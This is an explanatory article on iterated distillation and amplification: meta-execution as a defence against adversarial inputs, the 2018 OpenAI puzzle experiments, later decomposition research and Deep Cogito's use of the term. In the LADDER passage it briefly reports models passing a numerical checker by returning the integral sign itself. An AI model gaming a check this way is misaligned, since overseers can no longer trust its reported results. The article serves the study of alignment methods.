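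Voting makes failure more likely on some inputs. If X fails on a particular question 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time. Security amplification, the other remedy, is meant to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano's candidate method was meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent process an input together and no single copy sees all of it.

Christiano's example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of the agent might see a single word and answer questions about it, while other copies work out how the words fit together. The system could then understand the phrase without any copy reading all of it. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which the copies could make difficult by behaving partly at random. Christiano hoped that each round would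 multiply the difficulty of an attack. He later added that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

In 2018 Christiano paid for good criticisms of his ideas, including $3,000 for a point about security amplification (*Prize for probable problems*). A commenter in the same thread pointed out that meta-execution can carry out any computation, so an attacker might get the whole system to run a harmful program without corrupting any of the copies. Yudkowsky had raised a similar fear with his symbol-movers.

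The largest award listed there, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility here roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control. Smaller pieces give an attacker less to exploit, but they also give each copy less information for judging whether the whole system is still helpful.

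## What did the 2018 experiments test, and what did they find?

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested IDA on five small puzzles. They wanted to know whether X, the model being trained, could learn from answers it had helped to produce, without an external reward, and keep pace with a model trained on the true answers. X largely did, but a computer program took the place of H, the human expert.

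### How the training works

Each puzzle gives X a large set of facts, such as a table that maps each of 64 items to another item, and asks questions about them. H never sees the whole table. H can look up a single entry, and the reply is always correct, but H has to pass any larger question to X.

Four processes run at the same time. In the first, H answers each question by asking X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then giving a final answer. The system records every choice H makes. The second process trains a separate model, H′, to predict those choices. In the third, H′ takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions. The fourth trains X to predict H′'s final answers directly from the questions.

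H′ is meant to save H's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine the replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the puzzle. Its training continues throughout because X's replies change as X improves.

One of the puzzles uses a permutation, σ, which is a rule that rearranges the 64 items. The question is where item x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H splits an even power into two equal halves, and an odd power into two equal halves plus one more application. For the 13th power, this gives

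σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

The experiments used random permutations, but a regular one is easier to follow. Suppose σ moves every item five places around a circle numbered 0 to 63, and the question is "What is σ¹³(3)?" H′ asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 33. H′ asks for σ⁶(33), and X answers 63. H′ then looks up σ(63) and gives the result, 4, as the final answer. X trains on the original question and this answer, without the steps in between.

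This works only if X can already compute sixth powers. H can find squares and cubes alone by looking up entries, so X learns those first. Combining two cubes gives a sixth power, so X can learn sixth powers next, and then thirteenth powers. The system splits each question only once and relies on X to answer the parts. By the end, X answers in a single step, possibly by a method quite different from H's.

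### The five tasks

| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k applications of a rule | Apply half the power twice, plus one more step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined from earlier variables | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
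| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to the tree that contains a given point | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

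The shortest path task needs more than this, because H has to find the first point on the route without knowing the route. H asks X for one candidate, then gets a second by asking X again or picking a random neighbor of the starting point. If both candidates are real neighbors, H asks X for distances and keeps the closer one. If neither is, H picks a random neighbor. X's early guesses are worthless, but comparing candidates lets the system gradually improve on them.

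Training starts with puzzles of size 8 and works up to 64. The size increases whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Half of the new questions are about puzzles of the current size, and most of the rest are about smaller ones.

The 85% figure measures how often X agrees with the amplified system, whether or not that system is correct, so the schedule gives X no hidden access to true answers. X could in principle reach 85% by copying wrong answers. The researchers could rule this out only because they had chosen puzzles they could solve by other means.

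### What they found

X learned all five tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with a learner trained on true answers. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the goal as matching that learner's performance while using less information.

IDA also took about twice as much computation per question. The system calls X and H′ between three and ten times to produce one answer, and X then trains on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers takes roughly as much computation as learning from them. The researchers produced the answers on a second machine in parallel, so training took no more time.

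IDA's largest reduction was in the data H had to supply. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, hundreds of times fewer than the tens of millions of correctly labelled examples that ordinary supervised learning needed. X still needed a great many examples, but H′ and X produced them. Christiano and colleagues expect this reduction to carry over to realistic tasks, since splitting a problem with X's help is never harder than solving it without help. They also expect those tasks to require many more calls to H, because H′ might have to be a good language model to imitate how a person splits a question.

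X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. At each level of difficulty, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right. The amplified system soon became almost perfect on squares and cubes, which needed no help from X. Powers from 32 to 63 are four levels higher, so X could learn them well only after it had learned the levels below.

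Suppose, for illustration, that X miscopies 1% of answers at every level, each answer needs two correct replies from the level below, and the errors are independent. X would then answer 99% of cubes correctly but only about 73% (0.99³¹) of the highest powers. For the method to work on deep problems, X has to keep reducing its errors on easy questions long after it has mostly learned them.

The system answers subquestions with an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one, which seemed to make training more stable in early trials. X also processes each table once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

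### What the experiments left out

The result is good evidence that this kind of training can be stable without an outside reward, which the comparison with AlphaGo Zero had left in doubt. But the puzzles still provided some grounding, because H's method of splitting questions was correct and every lookup returned a true fact. Neither would be guaranteed if a person were splitting up a question about economic policy.

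Christiano and colleagues say the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can break down interesting real problems. According to OpenAI's announcement, IDA requires that a person can see what smaller parts make up a task and can do the smallest parts alone. In its example, a person divides defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. One of the smallest tasks is judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI had not yet used people in the experiments but planned to.

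The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask would come up reasonably often. For a real task, designers would have to anticipate the subquestions or find a way to collect them.

The experiments did not test whether alignment survives amplification or distillation. X had no incentive to mislead a fixed program, and the only bad answers to these puzzles were wrong numbers.

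For real tasks, the paper offers an argument instead of data. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person could ask copies of X about usefulness, cost and risks, and each question can be split further, for example into construction and maintenance costs. Even a very inefficient split can help, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. The authors point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite such problems. That makes some gain from teamwork plausible, but IDA needs a further gain in every round, and organisations don't get steadily better just by adding layers.

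### Early attempts to go further

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019), Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller called the 2018 paper the only one that had implemented IDA. They proposed three follow-up projects, on high-school mathematics, learning to run computer programs, and varying how much computation is used for each question. They were not working on any of these themselves.

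Their document also explains how distillation can fail even if H splits every question perfectly. Large multiplications can be split into small ones, but a small neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even when trained on correct answers. More generally, X can't always learn to do in a single call what a process that makes exponentially many calls to X can do. The 2018 puzzles had efficient solutions that X could learn, so they did not test this limit much.

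Ought, which had been gathering evidence on decomposition, and OpenAI both ran early experiments with people in place of the AI. Evans and colleagues say the purpose was to find out which incentives lead to aligned behavior. A later forum question, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, which received no replies, reports that Ought's attempts to split up reasoning failed and that many people lost confidence in the idea. The writer doubts that this rules out IDA, because Ought wanted subproblems that a person could finish quickly, which IDA doesn't strictly require.

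In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used decomposition to summarise whole books. Their models summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge a step without reading the book. This is much closer to a real task than the 2018 puzzles, but most hard problems are not already divided into parts the way a book is.

### Training language models to split problems

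The most detailed recent evidence comes from mathematics. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to write out subproblems, solve them in order and then answer the original question. For each training problem, the model produced four sets of at least three subproblems and made eight attempts at a solution with each set. A solution earned a reward if its final answer was right, and nobody supplied answers to the subproblems. A set of subproblems earned a reward if it led to at least one correct solution, or if none of the four sets did.

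The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over four sets of competition problems. "Ordinary" means step-by-step reasoning without a separate splitting stage.

| Model and training | Ordinary | Split into subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 42.7 | 40.2 |
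| Qwen3-4B, after training | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer training on hard problems | 49.9 | 51.3 |

Both models did worse when told to split problems before being trained to do so, so decomposition seems to be a skill that a model has to learn. After training, splitting worked better than ordinary reasoning. The headline gain of 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B overstates the benefit, because ordinary training had made that model worse. The gain over the untrained model's ordinary reasoning is 3.4 points, and with longer training on hard problems the advantage of splitting shrinks to 1.4 points. The advantage is larger when the model gets 32 attempts at each problem, at 81.6% against 76.9%.

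The models also needed a required minimum number of subproblems. Without one, they gradually began to write useless subproblems and solve the original problem directly. Liang and colleagues could use the known final answer to determine which splits were good, but IDA cannot.

Their models still write out subproblems when answering new questions. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to distillation. When a model keeps getting a problem wrong, a second model supplies subquestions as hints, and the first model then learns to produce the solution without the hints. This resembles X learning to do alone what it could do only with H's guidance. The training again depends on known answers.

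*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes another mixture of the two steps. The researchers collected 2,250 records of a 480-billion-parameter model calling itself on parts of long documents, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the records that passed a filter. The small model improved substantially after the equivalent of 48 hours of computing on one high-end chip. But it learned from a much larger model rather than from a team that included copies of itself.

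*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) trained a model without a stronger teacher. The model wrote easier versions of hard integrals, then still easier versions of those, and practised on them all. A 3-billion-parameter model went from solving 1% of undergraduate integrals to 82%. But the easier integrals are practice problems, and the model doesn't combine their answers to solve the harder one. Training also relies on a program that checks each solution numerically at five random points, and IDA is meant to work without this kind of outside check. The check had to be fixed because models were passing it by returning the integral sign itself.

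Splitting a problem into subtasks can also make a model process more text without improving its accuracy. On a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports that ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 93.2% and used about 400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem. A method that planned subtasks and carried them out separately scored 92.3% and used about 2,440 tokens. Such easy problems leave little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence about harder ones.

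*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for IDA. It compares nine models, from one with under half a billion parameters to one near the frontier. All nine scored the same on tasks that the designers had broken into parts, but the stronger models did better on the one task that could not be broken up. If this holds widely, even an early, weak X could help H on the right kind of task. Which tasks qualify "remains open", according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Some researchers have looked for ways to avoid the question. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists leave the task whole and only rule out answers that they can tell are wrong.

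Whether gains continue from round to round is also uncertain. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested a model that repeatedly trained on its own outputs after an exact checker had approved them. The model improved, but the gains did not accelerate, and given enough attempts the original model overtook the trained one. The training made existing abilities easier to reach but did not extend them. This loop had no H choosing subquestions, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from IDA, but the gains were limited even with a perfect checker.

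### Who still works on IDA

Christiano moved on to other training methods, partly because he came to think that the ability of the models in IDA's trees of subquestions limited how far the trees could grow. A summary of a draft review on the web page *ai safety* notes that little had been published on IDA since 2018 and 2019, but argues that several prominent alignment approaches of 2024 belong to the same family.

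The most visible current user of the name IDA is Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company founded in 2024. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and described their training as IDA. In the company's version, amplification means spending more computation on an answer, for example by reasoning for longer, checking the result or sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to reach the better answer more directly.

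By July 2025 Deep Cogito had scaled this up to 671 billion parameters. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) reports that training all eight of the company's models cost under $3.5 million, and that the largest matched DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model, with reasoning 60% shorter. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that the company raised another $43 million in August 2026, and describes IDA as a technique the company developed itself.

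Deep Cogito calls IDA an alignment strategy, but the results it published with both releases are scores on ability tests. Its amplification step also doesn't include H, whose choices set the standard for a good answer in Christiano's version. Deep Cogito presents freedom from the overseer's limits as the main advantage.
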